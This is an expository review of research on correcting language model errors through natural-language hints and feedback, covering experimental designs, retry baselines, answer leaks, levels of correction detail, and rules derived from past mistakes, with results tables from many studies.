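# Correcting language model errors with natural-language hints, and the effect of model size

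## What a natural-language correction is and how its effect is measured

A natural-language correction is text added to a language model's input that is meant to fix an error in its output. It can be a brief remark that the last answer was wrong or a detailed explanation of where the reasoning failed. The model itself does not change. Anyone who has used a chatbot for programming has probably written such a correction. For example, a user points out that the code crashes on an empty list, and the next version includes the missing check.

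Natural-language corrections appeal to people who oversee AI systems because they require so little. A supervisor can often see what is wrong with an answer without being able to write the right one, and very few supervisors can retrain the model. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024) point out that retraining may be infeasible for giant, closed models, whereas correcting an answer after the model has produced it requires no access to the model's internals. Whether the model uses the correction properly is a separate question, and harder to measure than it looks, because a second answer may be better mainly because the model tried again.

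### Prompts, parameters and training

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The starting text is called the prompt. It contains the user's question and, in a conversation, usually the earlier messages from both sides, since the model has no other record of them.

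Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that turn text into probabilities. Large models have billions of them, and developers set them in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Post-training is all later training. It usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without post-training, a model continues text and may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

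Model size usually means the number of parameters, but some studies use training compute instead, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses compute for Delphi, a series of purely pretrained models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and parameters for post-trained families such as Qwen3.5. The two measures can rank models differently, because a small model trained for long enough can use more compute than a larger one.

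### How added words change an answer

Write x for the prompt and y for the answer. The model defines a probability P(y | x) for every possible answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

P(y | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

The answer a user sees is one sample from this distribution, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. When a hint h is added to the prompt, the model samples from P(y | x, h) instead. The hint changes the text the model conditions on but leaves its parameters the same. In these terms, a correction works if right answers are more probable with h than without it.

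The hint therefore has an effect only while it stays in the prompt. Without h, the model returns to P(y | x), including the original error. The effect is also a matter of degree. If a right answer has probability 0.2 without the hint and 0.7 with it, the hint is good, but on average three in ten attempts still fail and two in ten would have succeeded without it.

Pan and colleagues call this kind of correction post-hoc. They distinguish it from correction during training, which changes the model's parameters, and correction during generation, which steers the answer. They also contrast feedback in words with feedback as a single score. A score is easy for an algorithm to use, but it gives little information about which part of the answer to repair.

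### Three forms of correction

The most familiar form of correction comes after a wrong answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) built examples by planting small errors in good responses. One response advised importing the programming library pandas, and they changed this to numpy, a related library that is wrong for the job. A user might correct the error by saying that the library is wrong or by naming the right one. The model then writes a second answer y₂ from P(y₂ | x, y₁, h), where x is the original question, y₁ is the faulty first answer, which remains in the prompt, and h is the correction.

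A hint can also come before the first answer, when there is no y₁ to retract. Van Adrichem and colleagues reworded a worked solution so that the answer did not appear, then placed its opening part in the prompt with the problem. The model saw, for example, the first 30% of the solution and had to complete the rest.

A standing instruction, such as "always give distances in kilometres", applies to all later answers. Its author writes it without having seen the questions it will apply to. General rules such as "do not rely on stereotypes" are often standing instructions, kept as fixed text in the prompt.

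The wording of a correction does not always show which form the user has in mind. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two leading commercial models each received the message "be concise" after giving a long explanation. One rewrote the explanation in a few sentences, while the other said it would keep its responses concise from then on but left the explanation unchanged.

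A result about one form of correction may not hold for the others, mainly because some forms include the wrong answer in the prompt, and language models tend to reuse their own earlier text. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who received code for one method of plotting data, UMAP, and then asked for another, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from the old code into the new code, which caused a bug. The bug did not appear when the old code was removed from the prompt. In 150 real conversations, they used a second model to classify responses and found carry-over of this general kind in 104 of 729 turns. They then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated filler of the same length and generated the responses again. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. Some would have disappeared in any fresh sample, but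 it is unlikely that all of them would have, so the content of the earlier answers seems to matter much more than their length.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran a larger, related experiment. They split the instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. When all the pieces arrived in a single prompt, 15 models kept on average 95.1% of their original performance. When the pieces were spread over several turns, performance fell by 39% on average, partly because the models attempted an answer too early and then relied on it. The simulated user supplied missing information instead of correcting mistakes, so the results are only indirect evidence about corrections. The size of the loss also varies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models lost accuracy under similar conditions,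 but the amount varied widely by model and task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents before answering, found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

A study that gives hints before the first answer measures how well a model uses information. If the study instead corrects the model after a wrong answer, the results also depend on how readily the model departs from what it has already written.

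### The attempt-and-correct experiment

In most studies of corrections after a wrong answer, a student model tries to solve problems and a teacher model writes the corrections it receives. A human can write the corrections instead, but this becomes expensive for thousands of problems.

1. The student model receives a problem x and writes an answer y₁.
2. A checking program compares y₁ with the known right answer or, for code, runs it on test cases. If y₁ is right, the episode ends.
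3. If y₁ is wrong, the teacher model reads the problem and the failed attempt and writes a correction h₁, under instructions not to give the final answer. It may also see privileged information z, such as a reference solution, that the student model never sees.
4. The program joins the problem, the failed attempt and the correction into a new prompt, and the student model writes y₂.
5. The cycle repeats until an answer is right or the attempts run out.

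In symbols, the teacher model samples hₖ from P(h | x, yₖ, history, z), and the student model samples the next answer from P(y | x, history, hₖ), where the history includes the latest failed attempt. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows ten attempts and keeps every earlier answer and correction in the prompt. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) also allows ten, but its main runs keep only the latest exchange and give the teacher model no reference solution. Klissarov and colleagues note that the teacher need not be stronger than the student and can even be a copy of it, because the teacher's advantage comes from the privileged information.

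In this design, the model retries only the questions it got wrong and keeps its right answers, so accuracy cannot fall from one round to the next, as Jiang and colleagues note. This kind of experiment therefore cannot detect a bad correction that would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The teacher model also sees the reference solution, which makes it better informed than most people who correct AI systems in practice.

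### Why the experiment needs a retry baseline

A language model samples its answers, so a second attempt will sometimes succeed without help. If a student model solves a given problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.2 and ten tries, that chance is 89%. Real attempts are not independent, because the earlier failures remain in the prompt, so researchers have to measure the effect of retrying instead of calculating it. The retry baseline is the accuracy the same model reaches with the same number of attempts but no informative correction.

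Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a sense of how much can hang on this. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to improve the responses with planted errors, once with feedback about the error and once without. With feedback it repaired 95.6% of them, which sounds like a triumph for feedback until one sees that it repaired 86.3% without. The feedback contributed about nine points. (The same model had planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.)

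A baseline also guards against mistaking help from the checking program for an effect of the correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an older model, review and revise its own answers on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but the whole gain depended on the program using the correct answers to decide when to stop. Without them, a round of revision lowered accuracy to 38.1%, because the model changed many right answers to wrong ones.

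The baseline varies slightly between studies. For sliding-tile puzzles, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a "repeat" condition, in which the model resumes from its last valid position with no feedback. Cupiał and colleagues send only the request "Revise your previous solution and produce a corrected solution". This request implies that the previous solution was wrong, so a bare retry differs very little from the least detailed correction, "that is wrong". The effect of a correction after subtracting the baseline varies a good deal between models and teachers.

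An improvement after feedback may come from retrying, or from the feedback supplying instructions that the first prompt left out. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, criticise comparisons that start from such weak prompts. Huang, Chen and colleagues had found a case in an earlier study of constrained writing, where self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. When they put the missing requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any self-correction, and the same self-correction procedure then lowered the score to 75.1.

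### Why it needs a check for leaks

A teacher model that has seen the solution may reveal it in a correction, which researchers call a leak. The student model then copies the answer, and the experiment wrongly counts this as a successful correction. To guard against leaks, Jiang and colleagues search each correction for the right answer and replace it with the word "masked" in brackets. Klissarov and colleagues combine a text search with a second model that judges whether the correction reveals the solution, and the two together flagged 0.3% of cases on average. Cupiał and colleagues used a similar judge and found leaks in at most 5% of teacher messages, and fewer when the teacher model had no privileged information.

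These rates are too low for outright copying to explain large gains. They are less informative about corrections that stop just short of the answer. In an example from Cupiał and colleagues, the puzzle asks for a grid made of four copies of a shape arranged in a cross. The teacher model states the exact rotation of every copy and withholds only the finished grid. This leaves the student model little to work out, and it solves the puzzle on its next attempt.

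Feedback on multiple-choice questions can leak the answer in a different way, because once three of four options have been marked wrong, only the right one remains. Jiang and colleagues looked for this elimination and found, somewhat surprisingly, that models often kept choosing the same one or two options instead of working through the list.

### Raw gain and normalised gain

Two measures of improvement are in common use. Raw gain is accuracy after correction minus accuracy before it, in percentage points. Normalised gain divides that difference by the share of problems that the model had wrong before:

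normalised gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

They can rank the same two models in opposite orders, as an invented example shows.

| | Before | After | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 30/60 = 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 92% | 12 points | 12/20 = 60% |

Model A has the larger raw gain, but model B has the larger normalised gain, because it gained 60% of the 20 points available to it, while model A gained half of its 60. The raw gain measures how many more problems come out right, and the normalised gain measures how often a correction repairs a failure. The normalised gain is usually fairer when the models differ in size, because larger models tend to start with higher scores.

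Normalised gain is not perfectly fair either, because the two models' percentages refer to different problems. The 20 problems in 100 that model B gets wrong are probably among the hardest in the set, while model A's 60 failures include many easier ones. Normalised gain also changes sharply when a model has few failures left. If a model gets 95 of 100 problems right, each repair of the remaining five moves the figure by 20 percentage points.

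Both measures count all improvement after a correction, including any that would have come from retrying without it. Suppose that retrying alone would have taken model A from 40% to 60% and model B from 80% to 90%. The correction itself then added 10 points for model A and 2 for model B, or 17% and 10% of their original failures, so it helped model A more on both measures.

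## How much a correction of a single answer must reveal

How much a correction must reveal depends mainly on which part of the task the model cannot do itself. Corrections range from "That's wrong" to a nearly complete solution, which leaves the model much less work.

### One error at five levels of detail

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, had language models translate requirements from plain English into signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how a machine must behave over time. One requirement was that a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, translated it as

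F[0,300] blind_closed

The formula has an operator, a time window in seconds and a condition. The operator F means "at some point", so a blind that closes for one second and then reopens would satisfy the formula. The correct operator is G, which means "at every moment".

Getting from the wrong formula to the right one takes four steps: detecting that there is an error, locating it, diagnosing it and repairing it. Corrections differ in how many of these steps they leave to the model, as five possible corrections of the blind formula show.

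| Level of detail | Example | Step it supplies | Work left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect, try again." | Detection | Find the faulty part, work out what is wrong with it and replace it |
| Where the error is | "Check the operator." | Location | Work out why F is wrong and replace it |
| What the error is | "This lets the blind open again after a second." | Diagnosis | Decide what the formula should require and write it |
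| How to fix it | "Require it to be closed the whole time, not just once." | Repair, described in words | Express this in the formal language |
| Part of the solution | "Start with G[0,300]." | Repair, partly carried out | Add the condition |

The user in the experiment gave a correction much like the one in the "how to fix it" row, and the model then wrote the right formula.

The levels do not always build on each other. "You mixed up cause and effect" is a diagnosis, but in a long essay the model still has to find the sentence. How much a location reveals depends on the length of the answer. In a formula with three parts, it is almost a diagnosis, while in a proof with forty steps it may reveal very little about what went wrong. Studies also divide the levels differently. Jiang and colleagues, for example, go from a bare verdict on the answer to a stronger model's explanation of the mistake.

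### Planted errors with three levels of feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues made the most direct comparison, giving the same models the same kinds of error with more or less revealing feedback. They took 500 difficult user requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, together with responses from OpenAI's model o3. Gemini 3 Flash then planted one small error in each response, in four different versions:

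- A causality inversion swaps cause and effect, so that a rise in interest rates causes high inflation instead of responding to it.
- A crucial omission removes a detail that the answer depends on. A database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes all of them.
- An entity swap replaces a name, number or library with a related but wrong one, such as numpy for pandas.
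- A logic reversal turns a condition around, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator.

Human annotators checked 64 of the altered responses and found that 92% were wrong. The method worked less well on creative writing, where 59% of 32 altered responses were wrong, so the main results exclude that category.

For each error, Gemini also wrote three messages from an imagined user, following instructions to keep them short, casual and slightly lazy. One gave the fix ("You put < instead of >"), one only rejected the answer ("Nope.") and one pointed out the problem. The messages about the problem mix two levels of detail, since some locate the error ("Check your if statement") and others diagnose it ("That's backward").

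Gemini 3 Flash itself and Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, then revised the faulty responses. In the baseline condition, they received only a request to improve the response, which did not imply that it contained an error. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had fixed the planted error. Its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

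| Feedback | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini and Qwen both did better with each added level of detail in the correction. Telling them only that the answer was wrong produced about a third of the total improvement. Pointing out the problem produced about 70% of it for Gemini but only about half for Qwen, which gained another 15 points from being told the fix. In a smaller test, a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, started with nearly the same score as Qwen but gained only 6 points from feedback.

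The results for the two weaker levels come from 400 errors per model, compared with 2,000 for the full fix, so the differences between levels are less certain than they appear in the table. An appendix gives a separate comparison for Gemini, with a baseline of 81.7%. In that comparison, "wrong" added 3.2 points and pointing out the problem added 9.2, about as much as the fix added in the full set.

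The appendix also breaks the results down by kind of error. A bare "wrong" raised Gemini's repair rate by about six points each for omissions, swaps and reversals, but lowered it from 84.8% to 79.6% for causality inversions. With about a hundred cases of each kind, the drop may well be chance. A model looking for an unspecified error may also sometimes change a part that was right. The rejections were not all equally bare, since one of the sample messages for omissions was "Incomplete", which reveals the kind of error.

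Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations. They used one model to find messages in which users objected to an answer, for instance by correcting a detail or asking "Are you sure?". A second model removed objections based only on taste, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan. Gemini resolved 89% of the issues with the user's feedback and 70% without it, while Qwen resolved 53% with it and 26% without.

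These gains are much weaker evidence than the results for planted errors. The model that scored the revisions agreed poorly with human annotators here (kappa 0.24). It also checked whether a revision did what the user had asked, which a model without the feedback had to guess. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from learning what the user wanted.

### Detection: the value of being told "wrong"

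Another experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that models often cannot recognize their own errors, even when shown a repaired version, so being told only that an answer is wrong may help them. The researchers selected cases in which the revision with feedback had repaired the error and the revision without feedback had not. Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

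Gemini 3.1 Pro should always choose the repaired response. It did so in 80.8% of 574 cases when Qwen wrote the revisions, but in only 54.6% of 205 cases when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. In the real conversations, it chose the repaired response 54% of the time for Qwen's revisions and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash's, although it is less certain there which revisions were really repaired.

The planted errors were detectable. Original responses won at least 96.6% of comparisons with altered versions, which differed in little except the error. Revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judging model seems to have favored. In one test, both revisions went through two rounds so that the one with feedback could be polished too. In the 123 cases where only the revision with feedback repaired the error, it still won just 34.2% of the time.

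Models are also worse at recognizing a successful repair when they could not have fixed the error without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash, judging pairs of Qwen's revisions, picked the repaired one in 87.7% of cases when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, but in only 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Studies that evaluate corrections by asking a model which response is better can therefore miss the repairs that depended on the correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this is why some earlier work found user feedback unhelpful.

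Telling a model only that its answer is wrong does not always help it much, however. In the experiments by Ye and Yin, a program translated each formula back into plain English so that a user could compare it with what they meant and either accept it or write a correction, for up to ten rounds. A language model played the user in the main experiments, and experts agreed with 629 of the 634 acceptances they checked. In one comparison, Ye and Yin replaced the corrections with a message that the formula was incorrect and an instruction to try again.

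| Model | One attempt | "Incorrect, try again" | Informative feedback | Advantage of informative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 26.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 26.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 88.0% | 98.0% | 10.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 89.9% | 99.5% | 9.6 points |

Telling a model only that its answer was wrong raised accuracy by at most five points over a single attempt, and did not raise it at all for the smallest of the four models. Informative feedback worked far better for all four.

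Some of this advantage comes from feedback that completed the request more than it corrected the answer. In 43 of the 500 requirements (8.6%), the author had left out something the formula needs, such as a threshold. That share is nearly as large as the whole advantage for the two stronger models, but much too small to explain the 26-point advantage for the weaker ones.

Saying only "wrong" probably helped more with the planted errors because the models had not made those errors out of ignorance. Each error was in an otherwise good response from o3, and a model that looked for it often knew enough to correct it. But a model that has chosen F because it confuses "at some point" with "throughout" is likely to make the same choice again if told only that it is wrong.

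### Location: where the error is

In 2023, finding errors looked like the main obstacle. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of simple puzzle, written by Google's model PaLM 2, with the first mistake, if any, marked in each. In one example, the model is sorting four words alphabetically and drops "hypochlorite" from the list in the fourth step. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five language models tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases.

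Tyen and colleagues then tested repair separately. A program cut each solution off just before the marked mistake and had PaLM 2 write a different version of that step and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. As a baseline for the effect of retrying alone, the program also cut the solutions at random places, which corrected 5% to 22%.

The paper's title overstates the result, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. The program used this location to choose where to restart and never gave it to the model in words. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the success of such restarts "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities the model used to write the original solution.

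Tyen (2024) points out in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that a supervisor may be able to spot a bad step without knowing the right answer, so telling the model where it went wrong is still an attractive kind of correction.

Newer models are much better at finding the step with the error themselves, so the claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors no longer holds for puzzles of this kind. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the test with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored between 83% and 92% on four of the five puzzles and 64% on word sorting. GPT-4 scored between 17% and 62% in the same comparison.

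Samanta and colleagues tested eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on harder problems, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time. If the final answer was wrong, the model was told only that, and had to identify the first faulty step itself. A program then removed that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. With a checking program to identify wrong answers, this procedure improved results by 15% to 31%.

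Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of restarts began before the first real error, and larger models chose the restart point more precisely. Three Claude models voted on where the first error was, so these figures depend on their judgement. Restarts from before the error led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarts that left the error in. Part of that ratio may reflect problem difficulty, because mistakes in easy problems are probably easier both to find and to repair.

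Detecting the error was the harder part. When the models also had to decide whether an answer was wrong, the procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. The models also became worse at recognising right answers over successive rounds. Reliably telling a model that its answer is wrong may therefore be more useful than it seems, since a model that can search its own reasoning can often find the error once it knows there is one.

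### Diagnosis: what the error is

If a model can find the faulty step, telling it which step is wrong should help little, and explaining the error may help more. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMErroR* with 200 questions about images. They gave five models a piece of reasoning with one planted error and, in some conditions, also named either the faulty step or the type of error. The four types were misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, applying the wrong knowledge and reasoning badly.

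| Model | Faulty reasoning only | Faulty step named | Type of error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 81.5% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.0% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% |

Naming the step added 1.5 to 2.5 points. On 200 questions that is three to five more right answers, so the effect could be chance, although all five models improved. Naming the type of error added 2.5 to 9 points. This could help because a model told that the image was misread can look at it again, whichever step the mistake is in.

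The models could not easily have supplied this information themselves. Even when Shi and colleagues told them that the reasoning contained an error, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the correct one of the four error types in only 66.65% of cases. The weaker group of human experts chose correctly in 76% of cases and the stronger group in 90%.

Stating the missed fact outright is more specific still. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, tried this with a compressed version of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules the player has to discover. They looked for moments when the model had misread evidence it already had, for example by taking two patterns to match when they did not. At each of these moments, they sampled new replies to three prompts: the original, the original with five sentences of advice to check its work,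 and the original with a computed note stating the fact the model had missed.

A reply counted as a success if its next step matched what a successful player had done at that point. On average over five situations, about 33% of replies succeeded with the original prompt, 23% with the advice and 68% with the note. The criterion is strict, because there can be more than one good next step, but it is equally strict for all three conditions. For the mismatched pattern, 11 of 16 replies succeeded with the note, 1 of 16 with the advice and 7 of 48 with neither.

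Advice to check an answer contains no information about the error, not even whether there is one. The model must still detect, locate and diagnose the error itself, and these are the steps that had failed. The note stated that there was an error, where it was and what was wrong, and left the model to decide what to do next.

The note also has to address what the model has claimed. In a smaller test, Aioanei and colleagues gave the model two computed descriptions of an action that had ended a level, and none of its 32 replies used either one. When a human wrote a correction that responded to the model's claim, 10 of 16 replies used it.

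For current models, the most efficient way to correct a single answer is often to state briefly what is wrong. A person can do this without knowing the solution, and the model then doesn't have to diagnose the error, which models still do poorly. If the model has made a slip that it can recognise, telling it only that the answer is wrong may be enough.

### Repair: when the fix is not enough

Models fail to fix some errors even when the correction states the fix. Qwen3-8B left 19% of the planted errors unrepaired after being told how to fix them. The smallest model that Ye and Yin tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved only from 6.8% to 7.8% after an average of more than eight corrections per requirement.

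In one of their cases, for example, a robot has to stay still in a room from 7:00 to 7:15, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, deliver it within two minutes and keep its speed below two metres per second. The first formula from Qwen2.5-3B covered only the first condition. It also used F where it needed G, as with the projector blind, and turned 15 minutes into 15 seconds. The user restated all four conditions. By the fourth round the model had corrected the first one, but it then repeated the same formula until the tenth round while the user kept pointing out what was missing.

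The user had already told the model that its answer was wrong, where the error was and what caused it. The model still had to combine four conditions into one formula, and it apparently could not do this. A correction could then reveal more only by giving part of the solution, such as a finished formula for the pickup. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave this kind of help when they put the opening lines of a worked solution in the prompt. It leaves the model less work, but the model still has to be capable of the rest.

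A model can also take a better next step without solving the whole problem. Aioanei and colleagues included computed notes like theirs in a larger package, along with test actions, reports on failing code and a way for the model to restart. They had the model play 25 games 39 times with the package and 39 times without it. The average score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without, a difference of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.67. Most of the difference came from two games they had used to develop the package. Because the package combined several kinds of help, the result does not isolate the effect of the notes, but it gives no sign that better next steps led to higher scores.

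They also restored failed games to a chosen moment and let the model play on. Without help, it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts. With help, the result depended on the game. In one game, the model had overlooked a bar that briefly turned orange. When play resumed from one point in that game, a message about the colour raised completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20. In three other games, a similar message raised the number of attempts in which the model mentioned the colour from 9 of 30 to 29 of 30, but the model completed the level 14 times either way. Missing the colour was probably not why it had failed in those games.

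## General rules that correct a whole class of errors

After a user corrects one answer, the model can make the same mistake in the next conversation. People write general rules to prevent this, but they have to guess what future mistakes will have in common with past ones.

Most methods for turning mistakes into rules follow roughly the same steps:

1. A program runs the model on questions with known answers and collects its mistakes.
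2. A person or a second model compares each wrong answer with the right one and writes a rule that would have prevented the mistake.
3. The program stores the rule, often together with the question that led to it.
4. When a new question arrives, the program selects the rules to use. It may take all of them, or only those whose original question resembles the new one.
5. The program adds the selected rules to the prompt, and the model answers.

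Unlike the corrections in the attempt-and-correct experiment, a general rule also appears before questions that the model would have answered correctly, and it may cause the model to get some of those wrong. The change in accuracy therefore depends on how many answers the rule corrects minus how many it makes wrong.

### How broad a rule should be

A question about dates shows why these rules are hard to word. In an example from *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (Wang and Li, 2023), Jane thought it was 11 March 2002, when it was really 12 March. Asked for the date a month earlier, the model counted from Jane's date and answered 11 February instead of 12 February.

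Suppose someone writes the narrow rule "If today is one day later than a person thought, count from the later date." This fixes the original answer. But the rule does not apply if the next question is about a man who thinks it is 11 March when it is really 10 March, so the model may make the same mistake again.

A broader rule, "Always use the true date and ignore what people believe," covers both questions. It fails when a question asks what date Jane wrote on a letter before she noticed her mistake. The right answer is 11 March, and a model that follows the rule answers 12 March.

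The guideline in Wang and Li's example was to "identify the correct date from which calculations should be made". This is right in all three cases, but the model still has to work out which date is correct, which is the step it got wrong originally. Compared with hints for a single answer, the guideline is closer in detail to "check the date" than to a fix. A broader rule is therefore more likely either to be wrong in some cases or to leave more for the model to work out.

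### Guidelines from a study assistant

Wang and Li built a complete system of this kind, called SALAM. A small model, the study assistant, receives a main model's mistakes together with the right answers. For each mistake, it writes an analysis of the likely cause and a guideline for avoiding it. When a new question arrives, the program finds the most similar stored question and gives the main model the old mistake along with a guideline. The assistant no longer receives the right answer at this stage.

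The study assistant was a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, trained on feedback that GPT-4 wrote about the mistakes of one main model, Flan-T5. Wang and Li also trained a separate version for each main model, using the guidance that led that model to a correct answer.

They tested the system on two sets of questions. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning puzzles, and they used 16 kinds. BBQ tests for social bias. In one question, a grandmother enjoys exploring a new city while her grandson stays at home feeling sad, and the model must say which of them is not resistant to change. The program collected mistakes from 80% of the questions and tested the guidelines on the rest.

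| Main model and test | No help | Past mistake only | Mistake and guideline | Assistant trained for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B), BBH | 42.4% | 37.9% | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| Flan-T5 (11B), BBQ | 76.6% | 79.8% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| LLaMA (7B), BBH | 26.1% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 30.4% |
| LLaMA (7B), BBQ | 24.7% | 31.3% | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B), BBH | 24.9% | 26.8% | 27.7% | 28.8% |
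| GPT-NeoX (20B), BBQ | 26.0% | 27.5% | 33.1% | 33.5% |

The largest gains were 6.6 points for Flan-T5 on BBH and 12.6 points for LLaMA on BBQ. Both came from the specially trained assistants, although the general assistant achieved most of the improvement. The guidelines themselves seem to matter, since all six scores were higher with a guideline than with the past mistake alone.

BBQ questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. LLaMA's gain of 12.6 points took it from below that level to slightly above it. Wang and Li found that LLaMA could hardly produce answers in the required form unless the prompt contained examples, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. Flan-T5 was already well above chance, so its gain of almost ten points is stronger evidence that the guidelines reduced biased answers.

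Accuracy depended on selecting the right guideline. The main experiments used at most one past mistake per question, and only if its question was very similar to the new one. When Wang and Li removed the similarity requirement on BBQ and retrieved more past mistakes, accuracy fell. With ten, it reached zero because the model was writing more guidelines instead of answering the question.

*Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (2024) also addresses the problem of selecting principles. A teacher model groups a student model's mistakes by cause and derives some principles for the whole task and others for particular questions. The method includes both because a fixed set of principles can confuse a model when they do not apply.

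All three main models in the table are weak by current standards. Wang and Li also tried GPT-4 on a tenth of the test questions. Its score on BBH rose from 72.9% to 75%, a difference of only one or two answers, and its BBQ score stayed at 98.2%.

### Low-level and high-level principles

Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, compared narrower and broader rules drawn from the same mistakes. Their method, LEAP, starts from a few solved examples, usually three. The model attempts each example 15 times without seeing the solution, and a program keeps the wrong attempts. The model then compares each wrong attempt with the correct solution and writes down lessons from it, called low-level principles. Finally, the model condenses these into about five high-level principles that do not depend on any particular example.

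Zhang and colleagues added one of the two sets of principles to a prompt that already contained the solved examples. The baseline was the same prompt without principles. The table shows results for two of the models on reading questions (HotpotQA and DROP) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH).

| Model and test | No principles | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 36.35% | 39.30% | 39.65% |
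| GPT-4, DROP | 72.05% | 79.55% | 78.60% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini Pro, HotpotQA | 28.25% | 23.70% | 25.50% |
| Gemini Pro, DROP | 64.60% | 67.15% | 67.60% |
| Gemini Pro, GSM8K | 77.8% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini Pro, MATH | 31.1% | 29.7% | 30.3% |

Neither high-level nor low-level principles were consistently better. In four tests of four models each, high-level principles scored higher in nine of the 16 comparisons and low-level principles in seven. GPT-4 usually did slightly better with low-level principles, while Gemini Pro always did better with high-level ones. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini Pro's low-level principles for HotpotQA were correct but wordy, repetitive and too closely tied to the examples they came from. They recommend trying both kinds on a separate set of questions before choosing.

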